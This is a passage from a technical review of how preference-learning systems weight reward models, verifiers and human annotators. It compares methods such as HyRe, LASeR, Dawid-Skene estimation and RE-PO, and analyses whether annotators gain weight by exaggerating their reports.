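| Number of heads | Equal weights | Weights learned from 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| 25 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 93.7 |

Increasing the number of equally weighted heads from 5 to 25 added 2.3 points, while learning the weights of 5 heads added about 1 point. Adding heads beyond 25 helped little unless the weights were learned.

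After 20 labeled pairs, HyRe's weights were about as spread out as if 43 of the 100 heads had shared the total equally. That number was between 61 and 76 for code, where the heads mostly agreed, and between 21 and 29 on datasets designed to make reward models prefer a response that ignores the instructions. Weighting helped most on the datasets where the weights were most concentrated.

### Which loss and which learning rate?

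With a single labeled pair, log loss did slightly better than 0–1 error on average across three safety datasets (80.3% against 78.9%). With ten pairs, it did much worse (81.0% against 85.6%), gaining almost nothing from the other nine labels.

This is probably because one confident mistake under log loss can reduce a good head's weight to almost zero. But both versions used a learning rate of 1, which is far more aggressive for log loss, so a lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

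For 0–1 error, a learning rate of about 1 worked well. With 20 labeled pairs, accuracy was 92.4% with equal weights and 93.7% with a rate of 1. It was 92.9% both at a rate of 0.1, which leaves the weights close to equal, and at a rate of 100, which puts nearly all the weight on the heads with the fewest mistakes. The formula from regret theory, $\sqrt{8 \ln N/T}$, gives 1.36 for 100 heads and 20 pairs, close to the best value in the experiment.

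These tests used at most a few dozen labels. With a fixed rate of 1 and hundreds of labels, the weights would concentrate much more. The experiments don't show whether learned weights would keep their advantage then.

### Labels from the wrong task

A large number of labels doesn't help if they come from the wrong place. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, compared weighted and plain averages of two reward models that can judge responses to both images and text. They drew 1,000 labeled pairs from the models' training datasets and based each model's weight on its accuracy on those pairs. They also tried weighting each model by its average score margin, as a measure of confidence. The average accuracies were:

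| Reward | Benchmarks with images | Text-only benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL alone | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3 alone | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Weighted by accuracy | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Weighted by confidence | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Plain average | 82.6 | 80.7 |

Accuracy weights scored below the plain average, by 1.4 points on images and 3.1 points on text. Both weighted results are closer than the plain average to Qwen's own scores, which suggests that Qwen got more weight from the labeled pairs. That would hurt on text, where Qwen is the weaker model. Qwen is the stronger model on images, but the plain average still scored higher there, probably because the two models make different mistakes.

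The size of the loss is puzzling. If the weights were proportional to accuracy, models that were right 85% and 75% of the time would get weights of 0.53 and 0.47, and the result would hardly differ from a plain average. Either the normalisation pushed the weights further apart, or something else differed between the runs.

Adding a third source worked better than weighting the first two. When Zhang and colleagues added a text-only reward model to the unweighted average, accuracy on text rose from 80.7% to 82.7%. They also suggest choosing the reward model by the type of input, which is the simplest form of gating.

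Lee and colleagues' HyRe experiments show more clearly how much the origin of the labels matters. They learned weights from mixtures of two datasets, one on math and one on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Weights learned only from math labels were right on 99.7% of the math pairs, compared with 72.6% for weights learned only from the other dataset. When a tenth of the labels came from math, accuracy on math was 98.9%. Using only math labels reduced accuracy on the harmless requests by less, from 88.3% to 84.2%. The labels used to weight a system that serves many kinds of prompt should therefore include at least a few of each kind.

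### When no source knows the answer

Weighting can only use abilities that at least one source already has. Lee and colleagues also applied HyRe to WILDS, a benchmark whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, such as images from a new hospital. The WILDS tasks involve classification or rating instead of preference pairs, but HyRe updates the weights in the same way.

On tissue images from a new hospital, learned weights raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%. On four other datasets they did nothing:

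| Task | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic online comments | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Product reviews | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Satellite images | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| Wildlife photographs | 30.9 | 31.0 |

Lee and colleagues suspect that in these four cases the data had changed in ways that none of the heads could handle. With preference data, the heads can represent different tastes that all fit the training data, and the labels show which taste applies. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Knowing the best single head's accuracy on each of the four tasks would help, because if one head did much better than the average, it should have been possible to identify it from the labels.

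### Weights without labeled preferences

Labels from the right task are expensive, so some methods estimate reliability from the sources' outputs alone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, did this for a safety reward model with ten heads. Each head scores one rule, such as avoiding stereotypes or respecting privacy. The researchers trained the heads on ratings from a large language model, then set each weight according to the entropy $H_i$ of the ratings for that rule:

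$$w_i = \frac{e^{-H_i/2}}{\sum_k e^{-H_k/2}}$$

Entropy measures how evenly ratings are spread over the possible values. It is zero if a rule gives every response the same rating, and highest if every rating is equally common. The formula has the same form as Hedge's, with entropy in place of loss. An extra unit of entropy reduces a head's weight by only 39%.

The method relies on a correlation between entropy and accuracy. In two safety datasets, rules with higher entropy were less accurate at picking the response that people preferred, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96, each based on only ten rules. The pattern may not hold elsewhere, because entropy doesn't depend on whether the ratings are right. A head that gave the top rating to a random 90% of responses and the bottom rating to the rest would have low entropy and therefore a high weight, even though its ratings would be unrelated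 to the quality of the responses.

On RewardBench's safety datasets, the entropy weights scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small network trained to set the weights for each prompt. Nearly all the improvement over equal weights came from one dataset of questions that a model should refuse to answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

With a different starting model, the entropy method's gain over equal weights was larger, from 77.7% to 83.1%. But random weights scored 80.6% on that model, so equal weights were an unusually weak baseline. The entropy method beat random weights by 2.5 points on that model and by 4.3 points on the first.

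*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines weak verifiers, which are models or programs that judge whether an answer is correct but are often wrong. Weaver first discards verifiers whose outputs carry little information and puts the remaining scores on a common scale. It then fits a statistical model in which the correct labels are unknown, estimates each verifier's accuracy from the pattern of scores, and uses the estimates as weights.

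The researchers say they weight verifiers because verifiers vary widely in accuracy, the same condition that favours HyRe. Running many verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so they also trained one small model with 400 million parameters on the answers that Weaver selected. This model kept 98.7% of the accuracy gain and cut the computation by 99.97%. A developer could do the same with a weighted ensemble of reward models, but would have to repeat the training whenever the weights changed.

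### Choosing one reward model at a time

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, avoid combining reward models at all. Their method picks one of four models for each batch of 16 prompts, using a multi-armed bandit, which is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options and learns only from the results of the option it chose. Each round has four steps:

1. The bandit summarises the prompts as a list of numbers, taken from the policy's internal representation of them.
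2. For each reward model, it predicts how useful the model will be on such prompts, and adds a bonus if it has rarely tried the model on similar ones.
3. The reward model with the highest total ranks the policy's responses, and the policy trains on those rankings.
4. The bandit updates its estimate for that reward model alone, treating a lower training loss as a better result.

Hedge scores every source on every pair and updates all the weights at once. The bandit gets feedback only on the reward model it picks, so it needs the bonus to keep trying the other three. But only one reward model has to run on each batch, and training took about half as long as with an average of all four. The bandit's choice also depends on the prompts. In a set of real user requests, it chose the Qwen model about half the time for math but favoured two others for creative writing.

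The same experiments include a direct comparison of learned and equal weights, because Nguyen and colleagues also trained a policy with multiplicative weights on all four models. Average accuracies on three reasoning tests were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average of scores | 73.65 |
| Average with learned weights | 74.05 |
| Classifier that picks a model for each prompt | 74.60 |
| Random model for each batch | 74.74 |
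| Model with the best RewardBench score | 74.87 |
| Pairs on which the models agree most | 75.41 |
| LASeR | 76.32 |

Learned weights beat the plain average by 0.4 points, but the difference could be luck. Both were run only once, and when the researchers repeated some of the other methods five times, results on each test typically varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points. Learned weights also beat the plain average by 0.2 to 0.5 points on three kinds of task with long documents.

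The plain average is probably a weak baseline here, since raw scores from separately trained models can have very different scales. A method that gives every model an equal vote did better than learned weights. It uses the models' rankings instead of their scores and trains only on the pairs where they agreed most.

Even choosing a model at random for each batch beat both averages, which suggests that some of LASeR's 2.67-point gain over the plain average comes from using one model at a time rather than from choosing it well. However, the comparison slightly favors random choice, which needed 25 rounds of training, while the other two methods stopped at 10.

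The classifier also learned from labels for the wrong task. It was trained on RewardBench's labeled pairs to choose which model to trust for each prompt, and it did no better than random choice on the reasoning tests. LASeR needs no labeled preferences, but its training loss is a doubtful measure of a reward model's quality. The loss is low when the policy easily learns to tell the preferred responses from the others, so a reward model that always preferred the longer response would produce a low loss even if people disagreed with its choices.

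### Other uses for the same labels

A developer with labeled pairs from the target task could also fine-tune on them directly. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on the tissue images, learned weights did better than fine-tuning with 4 or 8 labeled examples, but fine-tuning overtook them with more examples. Learned weights can only mix existing heads, which limits how much they can overfit but also how much they can improve.

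Fine-tuning can beat reweighting by a wide margin when labels are plentiful. On harmlessness, HyRe raised its ensemble's accuracy from 50.9% to only 57.7%, while a model fine-tuned on the full harmlessness dataset reached 73.3%. But the fine-tuned model did worse than chance on helpfulness, where HyRe's ensemble scored 64.2%, about two points less than with equal weights. Reweighting is also easy to undo, because it doesn't change the ensemble's heads.

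The labels can also set the weights of training examples. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) started with 155,577 preference pairs from Arena, a website where users compare the answers of different language models. They wanted a reward model for science, math and coding, and had 6,796 target pairs from those fields that were labeled more carefully. Their method first trains a reward model with every Arena pair weighted at 1. For each Arena pair, it then calculates how the loss on the target pairs would change if that pair counted slightly more. It raises the weights of the pairs that would reduce the loss, lowers the others, and continues training with the new weights.

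Replacing equal weights with learned weights reduced the average log loss on separate test pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. Always predicting 0.5 would give a loss of 0.693, so the reward model with equal weights had learned very little about the target task. The typical probability assigned to the winning response rose from about 0.52 to 0.57.

Driss and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed number of target pairs between training the reward model and setting the weights. At every budget, the best split used 250 pairs to set the weights and added the rest to the training data. This beat training on all the pairs, so fine-tuning and weighting can be usefully combined.

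One of their experiments comes close to weighting sources. They combined 45,000 pairs labeled by people with 110,000 labeled by Gemini 3 Flash, a language model. The mixture produced a worse reward model than the human labels alone when all pairs had equal weight, but a better one than either set alone when the weights were learned. The method learned a weight for each pair rather than one for Gemini as a whole, so it could keep the machine labels that helped and discount the rest.

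Learning so many weights takes a lot of compute because it means training the reward model repeatedly. To reduce the compute needed, Driss and colleagues used a reward model with half a billion parameters to train a simple rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text. The rule still improved on equal weights when they applied it to pairs that weren't in its training data and to reward models of up to seven billion parameters.

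## How can annotators be weighted when no correct answer is known?

The multiplicative update needs an observed preference from outside the sources, such as a customer's verdict or a reading from a traffic detector. In most preference datasets, the annotators' labels are the only evidence, so a developer has to use them to work out both which responses are better and which annotators to trust. It helps to start with an easier case, where each annotator's accuracy is already known.

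### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose one response in each pair is better, and annotator $i$ picks it with probability $p_i$. The annotators err independently, and before anyone votes each response is equally likely to be the better one. If annotator $i$ votes for A, that vote is $p_i/(1-p_i)$ times as likely if A is better than if B is. The ratios for independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add:

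$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ is better})}{P(B \text{ is better})} = \sum_{\text{votes for } A} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;-\; \sum_{\text{votes for } B} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Each vote gets a weight of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the log-odds that the annotator is right. An annotator who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 10% of the time gets −2.20, so their vote for one response counts as a vote for the other.

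If three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. When the first annotator disagrees with the other two, the weighted vote follows the first, who has an 80% chance of being right. Overall, the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a plain majority. The weaker annotators still provide evidence, and six of them agreeing would outvote the first.

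### One right source or many partial witnesses

Log-odds voting and the multiplicative update both come from Bayes' rule, but the update is used to infer which one source is right, while log-odds voting assumes that every annotator provides some evidence about the same fact.

Suppose nine annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently. Their log-odds weights are equal, and their majority vote is right 90% of the time. A method that ends up following one annotator is right only 70% of the time. The update would eventually follow one annotator even though all nine are equally accurate, because luck alone can give one of them most of the weight.

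The 90% figure depends on independence. If all nine annotators made the same mistakes, their majority would be right 70% of the time too.

### Accuracy from agreement alone

Two accurate annotators agree more often than two careless ones, and this makes it possible to estimate accuracy without any answers. Let $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If two annotators err independently, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals $a_i a_j$. Call this quantity $c_{ij}$. Three annotators give three such equations, which are enough to find all three accuracies:

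$$a_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\, c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the first annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, and those two agree with each other on 52%. The formula gives $a_1^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, so $a_1 = 0.8$ and the first annotator's accuracy is 0.9.

This calculation can't distinguish a mostly right group from a mostly wrong one. The equation holds for $a_1 = -0.8$ as well, because three annotators with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would agree exactly as often. The calculation also needs a lot of data. With 100 shared pairs, the 52% agreement rate has a standard error of 5 points, so it could easily come out below 50%, and the formula would then require the square root of a negative number.

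### Estimating answers and accuracies together

The standard method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, uses all the labels at once. It relies on expectation–maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between guessing the hidden answers and estimating how accurate each annotator is. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference pairs with three possible labels: A, B or a tie. The steps are:

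1. Start with a guess at each pair's true answer, such as the majority vote.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often they give each label when the true answer is A, when it is B, and when it is a tie. This produces a table of nine probabilities per annotator.
3. Estimate how common each true answer is across the whole dataset.
4. For each pair, multiply the frequency of each possible answer by the probability that these annotators would give the labels they gave. Then normalise, so that the three results sum to 1.
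5. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the first guess, and stop when they settle.

The table can describe an annotator's habits as well as their skill. For instance, an annotator who avoids picking a winner has high probabilities in the column for ties. If there are only two labels, the two answers are equally common, and each annotator has one accuracy for both labels, step 4 is the same as the log-odds vote.

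Suppose X, with an accuracy of 0.9, and Y and Z, with 0.6 each, label a very large number of pairs. Using the two-label version, the estimates develop as follows:

| Stage | X | Y and Z | Chance that X is right against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the majority vote | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| After 1 round | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| After 5 rounds | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| At the end | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

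The majority vote makes Y and Z look more accurate than they are because they help to decide it. After five rounds, X outvotes them for the first time, and the estimates take many more rounds to reach their true values. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best.

Dawid and Skene's method treats every pair separately, so it learns nothing from a pair that only one person judged. In 2013, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model for comparisons of items such as documents or images, now known as Crowd-BT. It gives each item a Bradley–Terry score and each annotator $k$ a probability $q_k$ of reporting the preference that the scores imply:

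$$P_k(A \succ B) = q_k\, \sigma(s_A - s_B) + (1-q_k)\, \sigma(s_B - s_A)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If A scores 1 point above B, a perfect annotator picks A 73% of the time, and one with $q_k = 0.8$ picks A 64% of the time. Because an item has the same score in every pair, we can compare annotators who never judged the same pair if their pairs share items.

### Reliability inside language-model training

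A language model's responses are rarely the same from one prompt to the next, so a fixed list of scores isn't much use. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, replace the list with the policy itself. If the policy gives the recorded winner a probability $P$ and the annotator's reliability is $\eta$, the probability that the label is correct is

$$c = \frac{P\eta}{P\eta + (1-P)(1-\eta)}$$

The policy then trains on the recorded label with weight $c$ and on the reversed label with weight $1-c$. Each annotator's new reliability is the average of $c$ over their labels, smoothed from one training batch to the next.

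In effect, the policy counts as extra evidence about the label, and its log-odds are added to the annotator's. When $\eta = 0.9$ and the policy gives the recorded winner a 0.5 probability of being preferred, $c$ is 0.9. If the policy gives it only 0.1, $c$ falls to 0.5, and training pulls the policy towards an even split. At 0.01, $c$ falls to 0.08, and the policy trains mostly on the opposite label.

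Cao and colleagues added this to DPO and three of its variants. They measured the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. The win rates, adjusted for the length of the answers, were:

| Training method | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RE-PO | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 48.3 |
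| SimPO | 28.3 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 40.1 |

All eight scores rose, but none of these runs weighted annotators. The datasets don't record who gave each label, so RE-PO treated all the labels as one annotator's, and the gains came from estimating how likely each label was to be wrong. Label smoothing, a much simpler technique that assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight cases.

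The 7-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B also depends on the starting reliability, which was set to 0.9. With 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the gain was between 2.4 and 2.9 points.

A separate experiment estimated a reliability for each of the 227 annotators identified in the MultiPref dataset. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. The baseline was ordinary DPO, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from estimating each annotator's reliability separately. A run with one shared reliability for all 227 would have helped to answer that.

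Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the policy's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. They also tested the estimates by treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth and adding known amounts of noise, and the estimates stayed close to the true reliabilities. But they warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels, and training on those labels would reinforce its errors.

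Huang and colleagues estimate annotators' reliability separately, before training the policy. They run Dawid and Skene's method, drop the pairs it classifies as ties, and train on the rest. Each annotator's reliability is their chance of giving the right label, averaged over the three possible answers. A second weight makes a pair count more when the reliable annotators agree about it. With five equally reliable annotators and the default scaling, a pair they all agree on counts about 1.7 times as much as one they split on three to two.

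They tested three training methods on two language models and two datasets. The length-adjusted win rate rose in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.1 and 11.7 points, although on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, two of the 12 scores fell slightly. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, the contributions were:

| Training data | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6 |
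| Equal votes, without the least confident labels | 36.1 |
| Equal votes, with pairs weighted by agreement | 35.8 |
| Estimated answers, all pairs weighted equally | 37.5 |
| Estimated answers, with pairs weighted by agreement | 38.3 |

Most of the improvement came from estimating the answers, but that step also classed 29% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes. Some of the gain may therefore come from leaving contested pairs out of the training data. A fairer baseline would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those with the closest votes.

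The annotators' reliabilities on MultiPref averaged 0.65 and mostly fell between 0.5 and 0.8. A few were below 0.4, mainly for people who had labeled very few pairs, so those scores are weak evidence of skill. The other dataset, a version of HelpSteer2, has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each label position in the data as an annotator. Each of the six resulting "annotators" is probably a mixture of many people, so the gains on that dataset can't be due to knowing who was accurate.

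### Annotators who are reliably wrong

An annotator who is almost always wrong is as informative as one who is almost always right, provided the system knows which is which. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this in a method called TriTrust-PBRL. Each annotator has a trust value $\alpha_k$ that multiplies the difference in reward:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k (r_A - r_B)\big)$$

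The system follows an annotator's labels when the annotator's trust value is positive, ignores them when it is near zero, and reverses them when it is negative. It learns these values together with the reward model.

The formula and Crowd-BT treat mistakes differently. If A is better by 5 points, an annotator with $q_k = 0.8$ in Crowd-BT still picks B 20% of the time, while one with $\alpha_k = 0.5$ in the formula picks B only 8% of the time. Crowd-BT therefore suits misclicks, which can happen on any pair, while trust values suit people who struggle with close calls.

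Hosseini and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots with simulated experts who each labeled different pairs. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target, and one of the four experts always preferred the worse behaviour. TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time. The best competing method, which filters out suspicious labels, succeeded roughly half as often, and a method that weighted all four experts equally almost never succeeded.

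A consistent adversary was more useful than someone who guessed. In a walking task with two reliable experts and 500 comparisons, replacing one of three guessers with an adversary raised the average reward from 263 to 533. This advantage disappeared with more data. An expert who reversed only some labels got a trust value near zero, because there was no steady pattern to invert.

Like the agreement formula, the method can't determine which side is right, because reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the probability of the labels unchanged. The solution is to start every reward at zero, so that the first training step follows the majority. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, this found the correct direction every time, but with one reliable expert and three adversaries, it never did.

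All of this evidence comes from simulated experts who share a single goal. A real annotator who consistently disagrees with the others may want something different, and inverting their labels would then reverse a sincere preference.

### Reliability that varies with the person or the pair

Many annotators judge too few pairs for anyone to estimate their accuracy separately. Researchers can instead predict reliability from characteristics that annotators share. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the same formula as TriTrust-PBRL but make the multiplier a function of the annotator's age, education, location and other characteristics. They fitted this model to 42,306 pairs from PRISM, which has 1,500 annotators.

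The estimated multiplier was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.16 higher for people in the United States, each relative to a baseline group. It was only 0.01 higher for people fluent in English. The paper interprets these numbers as differences in rationality.

The multipliers may instead reflect differences in taste. Each one measures how well a group's choices fit the shared reward, which mostly reflects the tastes of the groups with the most data. A group with unusual tastes would get a low multiplier however carefully its members judged. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, psychological and ideological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistently people rated harmful prompts. Their data came from a different task, but the result is a reason to doubt that the multipliers measure care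 or skill.

Reliability can also vary from one pair to the next. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every comparison its own weight. A label keeps its full weight unless the policy's ranking of the pair clearly disagrees with it, and a strong enough disagreement can reverse the label.

They also prove a limit on how accurately anyone can tell whether a single label has been flipped. Suppose an annotator would prefer A with probability 0.73, and there is an even chance that the recorded label was flipped. Even if the 0.73 is known exactly, the best possible guess about whether the label was flipped is wrong 27% of the time. At 0.95, it is wrong 5% of the time. A system can therefore reliably identify flipped labels only on pairs where one response is clearly better.

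In a test on 19,852 pairs, they flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random, trained on the noisy labels, and compared each policy with a DPO policy trained on the original labels. Their method won 53% to 55% of the comparisons, while ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 46% to 35% as the noise grew. But the method detected only about 30% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the others. It also won 53% of comparisons with no labels flipped, so some of its advantage did not depend on the added noise.

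### When agreement is only conformity

Every method that learns annotators' weights from agreement gives them as much credit for sharing a mistake as for sharing a correct answer. Suppose five annotators judge many pairs. Two always pick the longer response, which is the better one 60% of the time. The other three read carefully, and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors.

The two who go by length never disagree with each other. EM first gives them slightly higher accuracies than the careful annotators, then counts their identical votes as independent confirmation, and the gap grows with every round. It ends by rating them 100% accurate and the careful annotators 56% accurate. The share of pairs with the correct final label depends on the method:

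| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 80% |
| Weights estimated from agreement | 60% |
| Log-odds weights based on the true accuracies | 90% |

The log-odds formula works well here even though the errors aren't independent, but estimating accuracy by agreement makes it much worse than equal votes. Reward models trained on the same data could easily behave like the two annotators who judge by length.

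With at least four annotators, the formula for three can estimate one person's accuracy using different pairs of colleagues, and the estimates should be about the same. For an annotator who judges by length, the estimate is 60% with two careful colleagues but 100% when one colleague also judges by length. A gap like this shows that some annotators share errors, but not which group is right.

Real annotators can split this way, as the crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref did on some pairs. With two votes on each side, agreement can't determine which response is better. Weighting annotators by agreement also gives them a reason to guess what the others will say.

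### Audited pairs and repeated questions

The most direct remedy is to have a trusted judge decide a small set of pairs. Very few pairs are needed if the only doubt is whether the whole solution is reversed, with accurate annotators rated as inaccurate and vice versa. For example, if a reward model agrees with the judge on either 80% or 20% of pairs, ten judged pairs will show which about 97% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using this kind of outside evidence in future work.

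Estimating each annotator's accuracy takes more labels. In the example with five annotators, 50 audited pairs would usually be enough to identify the two who judge by length, since the 20-point gap in accuracy is 2.2 times its standard error. But testing all 227 MultiPref annotators on 50 pairs each would take 11,350 labels, more than a quarter of the number in the dataset.

A system should estimate accuracy from the audited pairs alone, or give them much more influence than the rest. If it only fixes the answers to 5% of the pairs and runs EM on everything, the other 95% still dominate the estimates, and the two annotators who go by length end up with an estimated accuracy of 98% instead of 100%. Audits also need to cover the pairs on which skill matters, because a set of easy pairs would make everyone look accurate. Where quality is partly a matter of taste, an audit measures agreement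 with the auditor.

Asking annotators the same question twice is cheaper than checking their answers against a trusted judge's. If someone gives two different answers, at least one must be wrong, so an annotator's consistency limits how accurate they can be. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices. If their two answers to each question were independent attempts, they could be right at most 80% of the time on average.

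Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in existing data by finding pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Giving less weight to inconsistent people would raise the average harm rating in PluriHarms, because the more consistent half of its annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such weights would improve a reward model. They also point out that repeats can't detect a person who misreads the question the same way every time. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass, as would the two annotators who always pick the longer response.

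## Can annotators gain weight by misreporting?

Under many update rules, annotators can gain weight by misreporting, because the system can only score the probabilities they report, which may differ from the ones they believe. Whether an annotator benefits from exaggerating depends on the loss, on whether the update factor is linear or exponential, and on what the annotator wants.

Hao and Duan designed their mechanism for annotators who may misreport to gain weight. Each annotator believes that the first response will win with probability $b$ and reports a preference probability $P$, which may differ from $b$. The system runs the usual update on these reports. Each annotator wants to maximize the expected total of their own weights over all rounds, which represents influence or pay.

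Annotators can gain weight by misreporting if the weighting rule is poorly chosen. In an example from Hao and Duan, an annotator gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An annotator who believes the first response has a 0.6 probability of winning and reports 0.6 gets 0.5 if it wins and 0 if it loses, for an expected weight of 0.3. Reporting 0.8 doubles the expected weight to 0.6, because the annotator then gets a weight of 1 if the first response wins.

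### Why the linear factor rewards honesty

With squared loss, the linear factor is $1-\alpha(1-P)^2$ if the first response wins and $1-\alpha P^2$ if it loses. Weighting these by the annotator's own belief gives the expected factor:

$$1 - \alpha\left[b(1-P)^2 + (1-b)P^2\right] = 1 - \alpha\left[(P-b)^2 + b(1-b)\right]$$

Only the $(P-b)^2$ term of the expected loss depends on the report $P$, and it is smallest when $P$ equals the annotator's belief $b$. An annotator who believes 0.8 but reports 0.9 raises their expected loss from 0.16 to 0.17.

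Later rounds don't change the conclusion. Each later weight is the current weight multiplied by further factors, so lowering the current weight lowers every later weight proportionally. This assumes that the outcome of one pair is independent of how well the annotator will do on later pairs.

The result is older than Hao and Duan's work. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) observe that the linear factor is truthful with squared loss. They also connect truthful updates more generally to proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score for reporting an honest probability.

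"Truthful" has a narrow meaning here, because $b$ is a prediction about the outcome, not the annotator's own preference. In Hao and Duan's first paper, customers decide the outcome, so an annotator who prefers the short answer but expects customers to choose the long one does best by predicting the long one.

### Why the exponential factor rewards exaggeration

With the exponential factor and squared loss, the expected factor is

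$$b\,e^{-\eta(1-P)^2} + (1-b)\,e^{-\eta P^2}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $P$ to zero and rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} + \eta\,(2P-1)$$

The extra term pushes the best report away from 0.5. With $\eta = 1$ and a belief of 0.8, the best report is about 0.90, which gives an expected factor of 0.881, compared with 0.874 for an honest report. After 100 such pairs, an annotator who exaggerates this way has an expected weight 2.2 times that of an honest one.

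Annotators can gain weight by exaggerating their reports. An exaggerated report makes the loss smaller when the annotator is right and much larger when they are wrong. But the exponential curve flattens as the loss grows, so doubling the loss reduces the annotator's weight by less than twice as much, which softens the effect of being wrong.

Log loss is worse. With $\eta = 1$, the factor is simply the probability given to the winner, so the expected factor is

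$$bP + (1-b)(1-P)$$

When $\eta = 1$, an annotator's expected weight is linear in the reported probability $P$, so it is highest at 0 or 1. An annotator who believes the first response is more likely to win therefore maximizes their expected weight by reporting 1, and otherwise by reporting 0. When $\eta = 0.5$, the best report for a belief of 0.8 is 0.94. A factor linear in the log loss would fix the incentive in principle, but log loss has no upper limit, so a confident mistake could make the weight negative.

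### Expected weight and typical weight

Expected weight is a strange thing to maximise, because a few lucky runs can dominate it. Suppose an annotator's true probability is 0.6 on each of ten pairs, but they report 1 every time under log loss with $\eta = 1$. They have a 0.6% chance of keeping their full weight and otherwise lose all of it, yet their expected weight is about four times what it would be if they reported 0.6.

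Under Hedge, the logarithm of a weight is minus the learning rate times the total loss, apart from a constant. An annotator who maximises the expected logarithm therefore minimises expected loss, and under squared loss or log loss, honest reporting does this. In the earlier example with 100 pairs and a belief of 0.8, exaggerating to 0.9 raises the expected total loss from 16 to 17. This reduces the annotator's typical weight to 37% of what honest reporting would give, even though it raises the expected weight.

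The linear factor has the opposite problem. For a belief of 0.8, the best reports are:

| Update | To maximise expected weight | To maximise its expected logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared loss, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Exponential, squared loss, $\eta = 1$ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Exponential, log loss, $\eta = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Hao and Duan's proof covers any annotator who wants a higher expected total weight, however they value that total. They say in a footnote that the result is difficult to extend to annotators who apply some other function to each round's weight. The table shows that truthfulness fails for one such function, the logarithm.

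### How much exaggeration to expect

At low learning rates, the incentive to exaggerate under Hedge almost disappears. With squared loss and $\eta$ below 2, the formula implies that the best report differs from the belief by at most $\eta/4$. At a rate of 0.12, the best report for a belief of 0.8 is 0.812. If the system averages the losses over a batch of 20 pairs with independent outcomes, the effective rate for each pair is 0.006, and the best report is 0.8006.

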